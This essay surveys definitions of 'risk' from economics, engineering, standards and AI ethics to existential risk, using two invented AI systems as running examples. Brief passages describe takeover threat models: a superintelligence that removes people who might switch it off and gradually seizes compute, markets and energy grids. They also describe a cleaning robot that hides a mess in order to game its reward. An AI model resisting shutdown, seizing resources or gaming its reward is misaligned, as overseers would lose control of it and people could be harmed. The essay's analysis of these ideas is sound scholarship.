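# What "risk" means in debates about AI

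## What "risk" meant before it was applied to AI

In everyday English, a risk is the possibility that something bad will happen. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often mean something narrower: the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, the end of humanity, an injustice that people already suffer, or a legal category that brings duties. A program that wrongly rejects job applicants is an AI risk if "risk" means a source of harm, but not if it means a possible cause of human extinction. Some of these narrower senses are older than AI and come from economics, nuclear engineering and product safety.

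Specialists in those fields have not agreed on a definition either. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the word. After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. Paté-Cornell (2025) still writes that there are several ways to define risk, some with numbers and some without.

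### A source of harm, or the chance of it

In the seventeenth century "risk" was another word for "hazard", a source of harm, and Thomas Blount's dictionary *Glossographia* (1661) gives it that sense. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 gives the chance of harm, and English speakers still use both senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates these and a third with examples about smoking. When someone calls smoking a health risk, "risk" means the cause of a disease. When someone says the risk that smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%, it means a probability. When a doctor calls lung cancer one of the risks of smoking, it means the unwanted event itself. These differences cause little trouble in conversation, but a list of "AI risks" can easily mix chatbots (a source), fraud (an event) and a one-in-ten chance (a probability).

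Engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a condition or source that can lead to harm, from risk, which is the chance of that harm. Harm is damage to a person, group, institution or thing. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the ocean as an example of a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one. The paper expresses risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards makes a risk smaller but never brings it to zero. Knowledge counts as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger from it. The fraction is figurative, since an ocean and a liner can't be given values to divide, but the idea also applies to AI, because the same model can pose a large risk in one setting and a small one in another.

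Kaplan and Garrick held that risk requires a possible loss as well as uncertainty. An heir waiting to hear whether an estate comes to $1 million or $2 million is uncertain, but nobody would say he is running a risk.

### Knight's measurable uncertainty

Sixty years earlier, *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) had defined the word without any such requirement. Knight, an economist, wanted to explain why competing businesses make profits at all. A firm that knows the probability of every possible outcome can, over many ventures, turn its losses into a fixed cost and add that cost to its prices. Its competitors can do the same, so profit has to come from situations in which nobody can attach a sound probability to the outcomes.

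Knight sorted judgements of probability by how far they rest on a class of similar cases. The throws of a die are alike, and anyone can work out the chance of a six without throwing it. The chance of a house fire can't be worked out that way, so an insurer has to count fires among houses that are similar enough, and the resulting figure describes the group better than it describes any one building. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can neither calculate nor count, because too few situations are like his. He still forms an estimate, and even an opinion of how far to trust it, but in Knight's view he has no valid basis for classing it with other cases. Knight used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

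In this sense a risk need not be bad, since even a lottery ticket with known odds counts as one. A danger does not count if nobody can estimate its probability. Applied literally to a new technology, this usage oddly excludes the dangers that people understand least.

How sharply risk differs from uncertainty is debatable. Knight wrote that the cases shade into one another, because no two houses are perfectly alike and hardly any decision lacks all precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, saying that people very rarely know a probability for certain outside textbook examples with fair dice and coins. Almost every decision is therefore made under uncertainty, and treating its probabilities as known is a deliberate simplification. That seems right, and it shifts the argument from whether a probability exists to how good the evidence for it is.

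### Expected loss, and two invented systems

Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the seventeenth century, but the habit of calling such a value "the risk" is much younger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its entry into risk analysis to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, an American report on nuclear accidents, and describes it as the standard technical meaning in many disciplines today. The expected loss is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity, where severity means how bad a harm is if it occurs. For *n* possible outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and severities x₁ to xₙ:

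expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The analyst chooses the unit of severity. Accident studies commonly count deaths. Measuring severity in dollars lets the analyst add lost wages and wrecked machinery together, but a harm such as discrimination cannot be included in the total until somebody puts a price on it.

Two invented AI systems illustrate the formula. System A is a hiring tool that handles 10 million job applications a year and wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 of them, at a loss of $1,000 each. System B is a general-purpose model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of carrying out, without human oversight, a cyberattack that destroys $100 billion of property.

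- System A: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × $1,000 = $10 million a year
- System B: 1/10,000 × $100,000,000,000 = $10 million a year

If risk is expected loss, the two systems pose the same risk. A regulator who went by that figure alone would pay up to $5 million a year to halve either risk and would have no reason to prefer halving one over the other. Many people will object to this, partly because of how the losses are distributed and partly because of how little anyone could know about system B. Risk analysts have proposed definitions that account for both concerns.

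### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick found "probability times consequence" misleading, because the multiplication equates a rare and huge loss with a frequent and small one. They preferred to say "probability *and* consequence". Anyone who asks what the risk is, they argued, is asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to these questions is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The risk R is the whole set of such answers:

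R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Without the probabilities, what remains is a list of scenarios with their damage, and this list is their formal definition of a hazard.

To draw the set, an analyst arranges the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The result is a curve that gives, for every amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Its far end, where losses are large and probabilities small, is the tail. Expected loss is the mean of the curve, and Kaplan and Garrick held that a single number is too small a concept to stand for the whole. Systems A and B have the same mean and hardly anything else in common:

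| Loss in one year of at least | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | practically certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 million | about 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $11 million | practically nil | 1 in 10,000 |
| $50 billion | impossible | 1 in 10,000 |

If system A's errors are independent of one another, the number of wrongful rejections has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 100 around its mean of 10,000, so the annual loss is between $9.8 million and $10.2 million in roughly 95 years out of 100. The standard deviation of system B's annual loss is about $1 billion, ten thousand times as large as system A's. Over a century, system A would cost close to $1 billion. System B would most likely cost nothing over the same period, but it would have about a 1% chance of causing at least one $100 billion disaster.

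The assumption that errors are independent is probably too optimistic for software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware parts wear out or break at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically, through flaws in its design. A bad update could raise system A's error rate to 1 in 100, and if nobody noticed for a year, the loss would be $100 million. But even if the tool wrongly rejected every applicant, the loss would not exceed $10 billion, a tenth of what system B destroys in one attack.

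Aven (2010), a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, argues against the mean as a measure of risk, using deaths instead of dollars. The expected number of deaths from a nuclear plant or a terrorist attack can be as low as 0.01 even though an extreme event could kill millions, and he thinks such events need separate attention. Aven, in *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, lists the equation of risk with expected value as a myth. Aven (2012), in *The risk concept*, describes a shift over the previous 15 to 20 years from probabilities towards events, consequences and uncertainties, but adds that expected values still strongly influence the field.

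One way to fix this while keeping a single number is to give large losses more than proportional weight. If a decision-maker regards a loss of $100 billion as more than 100 million times as bad as a loss of $1,000, system B comes out worse than system A. The weighted sum is called "expected disutility", and some authors define risk this way. Aven objects that this makes risk depend on the decision-maker's preferences, that the weights are largely arbitrary, and that some decision-makers will not want to state them in advance. The objection is strongest when an analyst reports to a public that disagrees about how much worse a catastrophe is than ten thousand small losses, because people who disagree about that may still agree on the curve.

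The triplets have a weakness that critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* had already found. No list of scenarios is complete, and worried readers are concerned about the ones that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and added a category for "other" scenarios to the list. They asked analysts to estimate its probability from whatever evidence they had, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened so far. They also replied that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness alone is not enough reason to reject reactors.

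The "other" category is probably small for system A, because the tool does one job. System B has no fixed job, and the cyberattack is only one of more scenarios than anyone could list. This is why Khlaaf considers assessing general-purpose models intractable. Her remedy comes from self-driving cars, where engineers first write down the conditions in which a car will operate, such as a highway in clear weather, and then assess its safety within those limits. She proposes doing the same for AI models, with a separate assessment for each intended use.

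### Definitions for products and for organisations

People who write safety standards needed wording that a manufacturer could apply. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies publish for them, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (the EU's AI Act later adopted nearly the same words). The definition does not specify whether to multiply the two. The meaning of "harm" matters more. In the guide's 2014 edition, it is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. System B's attack clearly qualifies. The applicants whom system A turns away have lost money, which is not an injury and not obviously damage to property, so a strict reader could conclude, without considering any probabilities, that the tool poses no risk in the guide's sense.

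ISO 31000, a risk management standard for organisations of any kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued it in 2009 and revised it in 2018. According to a note to the definition, an effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be positive, negative or both, so possible gains count as risks. The firm that sells system A could list as a risk the chance that it wins more customers than it planned for. Knight could similarly call a lottery ticket a risk, but ISO, unlike Knight, does not require that the chance be measurable. Kaplan and Garrick's heir faces no risk under their definition, but he would under ISO's if he had plans for the money.

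The reference to objectives raises the question of whose objectives they are. If the seller of system A does the analysis, the wrongful rejection of an applicant counts only to the extent that it affects the seller's aims, for example through a lawsuit, unless fair treatment of applicants is one of those aims. Aven objects on more basic grounds. He agrees that risk has to do with uncertainty but questions whether it is the *effect* of uncertainty, and he asks whether there is no risk if nobody has set any objectives. He expects that experts would interpret the definition in many ways. One reading, he allows, comes close to his own view, with risk understood as uncertain events and consequences, which an organisation then compares with its objectives.

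### Hazard, threat, risk and harm in a language model

Khlaaf wrote her paper for the security company Trail of Bits, partly out of frustration that AI researchers use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In her example, the **hazard** is a language model's tendency to generate text with bias that harms or benefits some groups more than others. The hazard exists even if nobody has yet acted on any of that text.

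The **risk** is the hazard together with an assessment of its severity and likelihood. Khlaaf rates the severity in her example as "critical" because incitement or discrimination could injure several people physically or mentally, or a consequential error could affect many. She rates the likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

A **threat**, a term from computer security, is an undesirable event that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An intruder slipping slanted text into the model's training data would be a threat to the model's integrity, and it could lead to the hazard by making the output biased. The **harm** comes last, for instance when an employer relies on a biased summary and a qualified person loses a job.

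The vocabulary reflects two different jobs. Safety engineers prevent a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers protect the system from outside threats. Khlaaf concludes that cybersecurity scoring methods, which rank weaknesses an attacker could exploit, are a poor way to measure a model's effects on people. She also rejects the idea that a system is safe if it does what its makers intend. A hiring tool may meet its specification perfectly and still harm applicants, because the specification itself can cause the harm.

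She compares hazards using a grid from an American military safety standard. The grid has four categories of severity, numbered from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, and five of frequency, lettered from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The biased language model falls in cell 2C. System A, which causes about 27 wrongful rejections a day, would go in 2A, critical and frequent. System B would go in 1D or 1E, catastrophic but remote or improbable.

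So the grid separates two systems with the same expected loss, but only coarsely. The top severity category includes any accident that causes a single death or a significant loss of assets, so a $100 billion attack falls in the same category as far smaller accidents. Khlaaf describes the resulting index as a product of probability and severity, but the cells are only labels, and somebody still has to decide whether 2A is worse than 1E.

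Somebody also has to supply the likelihoods, which Khlaaf calls an open problem for AI because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Her "occasional" is an illustrative likelihood that she didn't measure.

### What the probabilities rest on

Kaplan and Garrick argued that analysts should use probabilities even when data are scarce, because they then have nothing else to use. They distinguished frequency, which is counted over repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of confidence, so a one-off event can have a probability like any other. To define the scale, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident that it will win as that they would draw a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Kaplan later insisted that such a probability need not depend on temperament,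 since two people with the same evidence should arrive at the same number.

Kaplan and Garrick differ here from Knight, who agreed that people make such estimates all the time but saw a great theoretical difference between an estimate and an insurer's table. But they also wanted analysts to show how unsure they are, which brings them closer to Knight. When something happens repeatedly and nobody knows the exact frequency, they asked for a range of possible frequencies with a probability for each, which gives a family of risk curves instead of one. For system A, these curves would be close together, because an auditor who rechecked 100,000 decisions and found 100 wrongful rejections could be fairly sure that the true rate is between 0.8 and 1.2 per 1,000.

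Aven accepts probabilities as degrees of belief but denies that they describe all of the risk. He defines risk as events and their consequences together with the uncertainty about both. The definition needs both parts. The number of people who die on a country's roads changes little from year to year, so anyone who equated risk with uncertainty would have to call road traffic a small risk even though it kills thousands. By that standard, System A's 10,000 wrongful rejections a year would also be a small risk, because an analyst can predict the number to within a few per cent.

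Aven wants a description of risk to include the background knowledge behind the probabilities. He writes it as (A, C, U, P, K), where A stands for the events, C for their consequences, U for the uncertainty, P for the analyst's probabilities and K for the knowledge on which they are based. His example is an analyst in the 1970s assessing the future health of divers on offshore oil projects. Suppose the analyst puts the chance that a diver will have health problems from the work within 30 years at 1%. That figure would have been defensible given what people knew then, because there were no strong signs of danger. Many divers later fell seriously ill. People had understood little about the effects of diving, and a reader who saw only the 1% had no way to notice that weakness in the estimate.

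Aven argues that analysts cannot turn all of their ignorance into probabilities. One example is an investment study that assumes an oil price of $100 a barrel. The analysts can replace that assumption with a range of prices and a probability for each, but then they have to assume something else, for instance that future prices will behave like past ones. Since the probabilities will always depend on some background knowledge, Aven asks only that analysts state it, using words where numbers would be falsely precise.

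By this standard, the descriptions of systems A and B differ even though their expected losses are equal. The figure of 1 in 1,000 for the hiring tool could rest on an audit, while the example simply stipulates the figure of 1 in 10,000 for the general-purpose model. In practice, the second figure would be an estimate in Knight's sense, since nobody has a long series of $100 billion attacks to count. In his vocabulary, system A would carry a risk and system B an unmeasurable uncertainty. If the true chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, system B's expected loss would be $100 million a year, ten times that of system A. If it were 1 in a million, the expected loss would be $100,000. Ten years without an attack would do little to show whether the annual chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, because the probability of such a decade is 99.9% in the first case and 99.0% in the second.

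## Risk as extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future (from 2002)

Engineers and economists consider severity alongside probability, in a formula, a curve or a grid. In 2002 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom put the most severe outcomes in a category of their own, which he called existential risks. Researchers and forum writers who took up his idea later used "AI risk" to mean the part that AI might play in such an outcome. They use the phrase to refer to a particular ending for humanity, whether its probability is one in three or one in a million.

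### Global and terminal

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability, by which he means the best current subjective estimate. He divides intensity into "endurable" and "terminal". People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so a lifetime prison sentence is terminal for one person and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. Scope and intensity together give six kinds of risk, which he illustrates with these examples:

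| Who is affected | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| A local population | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| All of humankind | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from them. He calls the first two extremely horrible, and any of the three could destroy a persecuted people or a targeted city.

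For Bostrom, an existential risk can have any probability, however low, though a higher probability makes it more serious. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule out the disaster with the knowledge of the time. He also counts nuclear war, because nobody can be sure humankind would survive it. Knight would have called both cases uncertainty rather than risk.

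Bostrom sorts existential risks into four groups, and only the first requires a sudden end. In a "bang", an accident or a deliberate act wipes out intelligent life. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into the far more advanced civilisation that he calls posthumanity. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but is confined to a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

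AI appears among the bangs as "badly programmed superintelligence". In Bostrom's example, people build a machine far more intelligent than they are and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, but he offered the ranking only as a starting point for discussion. Superintelligence came fourth, after the malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Like Kaplan and Garrick, he added a category for risks nobody had thought of.

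### Revisions, and the trouble with "potential"

Bostrom and Milan Ćirković extended the table in a 2008 book. According to Torres's *A New Typology of Risks* (2015), an existential risk in their version had to be terminal in intensity and "transgenerational" in scope, so that later generations counted explicitly. Torres takes this typology to rest on the familiar product of probability and consequences, but the table doesn't need the multiplication, since a reader can place a harm in it without knowing how likely the harm is.

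In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition. An existential risk was now one that could cause the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or could drastically and permanently destroy that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) why the definition includes "premature". The universe will one day be unable to support life, so extinction is certain, and only early extinction can be a catastrophe that matters to anybody's decisions. She also explains why such definitions avoid the phrase "human species". If humans evolved into something else, or if another intelligent and sentient species replaced them, the things that make humanity's future valuable might survive. She allows that even an AI takeover that ended humanity need not qualify, provided the AI then created large numbers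 of beings with good lives.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and defined an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He distinguishes three kinds of catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Greaves treats Ord's definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent, although Ord's sounds narrower because it mentions only humanity. Ord did not mean to exclude animals, the environment or successors to *Homo sapiens*, according to his explanation quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis in *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

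Both definitions depend on the word "potential", which Greaves concludes has to mean the expected value of humanity's future, not the best future still possible. She considers a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. Most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe, but the best possible future is still open, so under the second meaning humanity's potential would be intact. Suppose instead that potential means expected value, a free future is worth 100 units, a future under the dictatorship is worth 1, and freedom had seemed practically certain. The takeover then cuts the expected value of the future from 100 to about 2 (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1), so it counts as an existential catastrophe.

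That repair also lets in temporary disasters. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, after which the world returns to normal. The loss of value could be as large as that from extinction, but it isn't permanent. She suggests adding a condition of permanence to exclude such cases, since nobody in the field worries about brief disasters of that kind. The Alignment Forum's reference page, *Existential risk*, defines the term by "astronomically large negative consequences for humanity" and mentions permanence only in its examples, so its definition, read literally, includes the sadist case.

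### Counting people who do not exist yet

A disaster that killed half of humanity would be worse than anything in recorded history, so it is not obvious why extinction should belong in a higher category. The usual reason is the number of people who could live later if humanity survives. A calculation with invented round numbers shows how much these future people affect the comparison.

1. About 8 billion people are alive now. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, with 10 billion births in each century. That makes 10,000 × 10 billion = 100 trillion future people.
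2. Suppose one disaster kills 4 billion people and the population later recovers, while another kills all 8 billion. If only deaths count, the second is twice as bad. If the lives that never happen count too, it is about 25,000 times as bad.
3. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Counting future people, it saves about 100 million.
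4. To save 100 million lives in expectation, a project against the smaller disaster would have to lower its probability by 2.5 percentage points, which is 25,000 times as much.

System B's mean was modest and so obscured a rare catastrophe. By contrast, when a danger has some chance of causing extinction, that chance accounts for almost all of the expected loss. Greaves describes the conclusion many authors have drawn, that even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction could plausibly be worth more than almost anything else a person could do.

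One objection is that the argument still works when the probability of extinction is absurdly small. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 100,000 lives, so anyone who can invent a scenario and defend that estimate can claim priority over a programme that will certainly save 50,000 people. No evidence could distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, although the second figure would reduce the expected loss to 100 lives.

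People who worry about AI usually reply that the probability isn't tiny. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that AI reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and Rohin Shah, who summarised the estimate in his *Alignment Newsletter* in January 2020, presented him as one of the optimists. This reply is a good reason to think the problem deserves attention, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to fund one more research paper, because that paper may well change the 10% by only one in a billion. Greaves has a different reply, which concerns only the definition. Readers who distrust expected value can substitute the measure from their preferred decision theory without giving up the concept of existential catastrophe.

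High stakes also don't determine when to act. Robin Hanson, an economist whose views Shah summarised in the same issue, thought that perhaps a hundred people should monitor the problem, but that most of the effort should wait until there was a concrete design to work on. He also thought that confident predictions of doom in the meantime would teach the public to ignore later warnings. His case for waiting relied on progress being slow and incremental, so it is weaker if capable systems arrive quickly.

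The other main objection is to counting all 100 trillion people. "Totalists" count them because they judge the world by the total welfare of everyone who will ever live. On "person-affecting" views, roughly, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. Greaves says it is unclear what these views imply about extinction, but if they exclude future people from the sum, the ratio in step 2 falls from 25,000 back to 2. She also mentions views that give strong priority to reducing suffering, on which a future with fewer people could be better, and authors who think humans harm other animals so much that an early extinction would be a net gain.

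Discounting has a similar effect. If lives count 1% less for each year further in the future, as economists routinely assume for money, the million-year future counts as about 10 billion people, and extinction is only four or five times as bad as the loss of 4 billion. Defenders of the argument answer that later money is worth less because people could have invested it sooner, whereas a death in the year 3000 is as bad as one today.

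Greaves answers the moral objections by noting that the conclusion doesn't depend on totalism, since some philosophers think extinction would be terrible for reasons other than lost welfare. People who don't mind extinction may still need the concept, because a permanent worldwide tyranny would harm people who do exist. These replies are good reasons to keep the category, but they don't justify the factor of 25,000. That figure comes almost entirely from a moral premise and a guess about how long humanity will last, and evidence about AI systems can't confirm either. Even without the factor, 8 billion deaths would be the worst event in history.

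### Accidents of any size

The phrase "AI risk" had this sense by 2012. That year Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a research institute devoted to the dangers of superintelligence, defined it as "the risk of AI-caused extinction" in a series called *AI Risk and Opportunity*.

Machine-learning researchers needed problems they could run experiments on. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of a real AI system. Their main example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because the quickest route leads through it, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depends on seeing no mess. The paper also covers how to supervise a system when checking every action is impractical, how a system can try new actions without doing damage, and how it should behave in surroundings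 unlike those it was trained in.

This definition covers a much narrower range of causes than Bostrom's. It leaves out misuse, since a terrorist who builds a weapon with AI intends the harm. But the harm can be of any size, so a broken vase counts, and system A's wrongful rejections would too if they came from a flaw in its design.

Some people in the existential-risk community saw an opportunity in that and proposed saying "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". A car crash caused by faulty software, the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 and a runaway superintelligence would all be points on one scale. Sceptics and worriers could agree on the scale and argue only about how severe an accident to worry about. The word "accident" also makes clear that a machine doesn't have to be malicious to be dangerous.

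Others thought the proposal conceded too much. In the discussion below *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post, one commenter complained that "accident" sounds minor. Another critic of the term pointed out that an accident is a departure from how a system normally works, while the fear about superintelligence is that it will cause a disaster by doing exactly what it was specified to do. Khlaaf made the same point about much more ordinary software.

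### An argument over what "AI risk" abbreviates

The two narrower meanings soon merged. By 2020, many people on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this community writes, used "AI risk" to mean an accidental, technical danger large enough to end humanity. Shah's newsletter issue was titled *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (people who give great weight to the far future). Wei Dai, a regular contributor, objected that the title could only mean *some forms* of AI risk.

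Shah replied that people now understood the term in its narrow sense. AI Impacts, a research project, had interviewed four optimists about AI safety, including Shah, and all four had argued against the same danger, a system that pursues goals other than ours and works against us. He was writing for a wide audience and preferred to follow common usage. He said that perhaps five people reading the thread had clear terms for the different dangers, while everybody else used a "confusing mishmash".

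Matthew Barnett, another participant, defended the narrow sense by arguing that people hold back their opinions about a problem when they hear it called technical, and are less likely to take sides when they hear it called accidental. If the term also covered philosophical mistakes and deliberate misuse, he expected journalists to turn it into a buzzword for stories about killer robots from the *Terminator* films, and machine-learning researchers to stop trusting anyone associated with it. He compared it with "biorisk", which nobody uses for the loss of biodiversity.

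Dai wanted "AI risk" to mean any existential risk that AI causes, and cited Muehlhauser's definition as the earliest considered use he could find. He compared using the term for only one kind of AI risk to using "apple" only for red apples. He also thought the narrow sense relied on a line between accidents and misuse that doesn't exist. For example, an AI might persuade people of a false moral theory, and they might then order their AIs to do terrible things, which is hard to classify as either. He added that the *Terminator* films are about a technical accident, though not a very realistic one, so the narrow definition wouldn't stop newspapers from mentioning them.

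Barnett said Dai had mostly convinced him, chiefly with the historical argument. Shah hadn't changed his mind about usage. His evidence was weak, since it came from only four interviews and Dai suspected that AI Impacts' wording of the question had suggested the narrow sense. One early title isn't much evidence for the broad sense either. Dai's practical point seems stronger than his history. Readers who think "AI risk" includes reckless competition between developers will be more reassured than the interviews justify when they read that it will probably be solved. When pressed, Shah said he was optimistic about the other dangers as well, but that conversations the previous week had made him less optimistic about competitive races.

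Neither side proposed including smaller-scale harms. The open letters of 2023 brought the extinction sense of "risk" to a much larger public, which had not followed this debate.

### Sudden takeover and gradual collapse

All these participants assumed that a biased hiring tool and the end of humanity are separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, challenges that assumption but keeps the same definition of existential risk. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two causal paths to the same kind of outcome.

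On the conventional path, which Kasirzadeh calls **decisive**, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Arguments for this path usually depend on two theses. The first is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. The second is that very different goals require similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible has reason to eliminate people, because they might turn it off and their bodies contain useful material. In Kasirzadeh's account of how the damage would spread, the system first gains control of computing resources, then uses them to gain influence over markets, factories and energy grids. Each gain makes the next one easier,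 and nothing in the surrounding world resists strongly enough to stop the system.

The **accumulative** path starts with many AI systems, none superintelligent, each causing limited damage in one part of society. The damage spreads to neighbouring parts, disruptions reinforce one another, and institutions gradually lose their ability to recover. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

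Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that she names MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and people censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets. People riot, and governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust what they read. Each country is too busy with its own emergency to help coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

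If she is right, some of the harms that the community had set aside as "ethical" or "social" contribute to existential risk. She claims this only for social harms that could have significant systemic effects. The distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes also affects what governments should do. A decisive catastrophe calls for central control of advanced AI development, somewhat like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas an accumulative one calls for many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

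The definition of existential risk already included gradual catastrophes, such as Bostrom's "whimpers", which he defines as gradual. Ord, however, says that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh adds a mechanism by which ordinary harms from ordinary AI systems could lead to a gradual catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered every time. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can become global but poor evidence that it can become permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. That puts COVID-19 among the endurable harms in Bostrom's table. In MISTER, too, Kasirzadeh describes the collapse in detail but says little about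 why the survivors could never rebuild.

The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the real world is complicated and a model should reflect that. She calls for monitoring and computer simulations to find the thresholds beyond which a society stops recovering. This is a reasonable research programme, but until somebody finds those thresholds, an advocate can describe almost any AI harm as a step towards collapse, and nobody can show otherwise. A category that includes every harm would not help anyone decide which to deal with first.

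### Systems A and B

System A's wrongful rejections belong in the endurable column of Bostrom's table. A rejected applicant may suffer from losing $1,000, but humankind's future would be unaffected even if the tool rejected all 10 million applications.

System B's attack is a disaster by any ordinary standard, and it destroys a hundred times as much property as the threshold some US state laws would later set for a "catastrophic" risk. But $100 billion is around a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and people would rebuild, so the attack is endurable too. It would still be endurable if its probability rose from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, because a loss that humanity can recover from is not existential, however likely it is.

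On the accumulative path, system B's attack could set off the collapse of a society that thousands of tools like system A had helped to weaken. Suppose that one such attack in a million would lead to a permanent worldwide collapse as bad as extinction. The annual chance of that collapse is then 1 in 10 billion, which gives an expected loss of 10,000 lives a year if we count 100 trillion future people. The one in a million is invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real figure. Neither system poses an existential risk unless the loss is both permanent and global.

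## Risk as harm to particular people and groups (from 2016)

Researchers in AI ethics study injustice and damage from systems already in use, and they begin by asking who in particular is harmed. People who study extinction rarely need to ask this, because extinction would affect everyone. Many AI ethics researchers prefer the word "harm" to "risk". The damage they describe has already happened, and it falls much more heavily on some groups than on others, a difference that averages hide.

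An early case involved COMPAS, a program American courts used to give defendants a "risk score" that estimated how likely they were to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. "Risk" here meant only the danger a defendant might pose to the public, so the score gave judges no information about the danger the program posed to the defendant.

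The program's maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group X will reoffend and 20 of 100 in group Y. A program labels 50 people in group X as high-risk, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in group Y, of whom 16 reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the people labeled high-risk reoffend, and 80% of those who reoffend were labeled high-risk. But 10 of the 50 people in group X who don't reoffend are also labeled high-risk (20%), compared with 4 of the 80 in group Y (5%).

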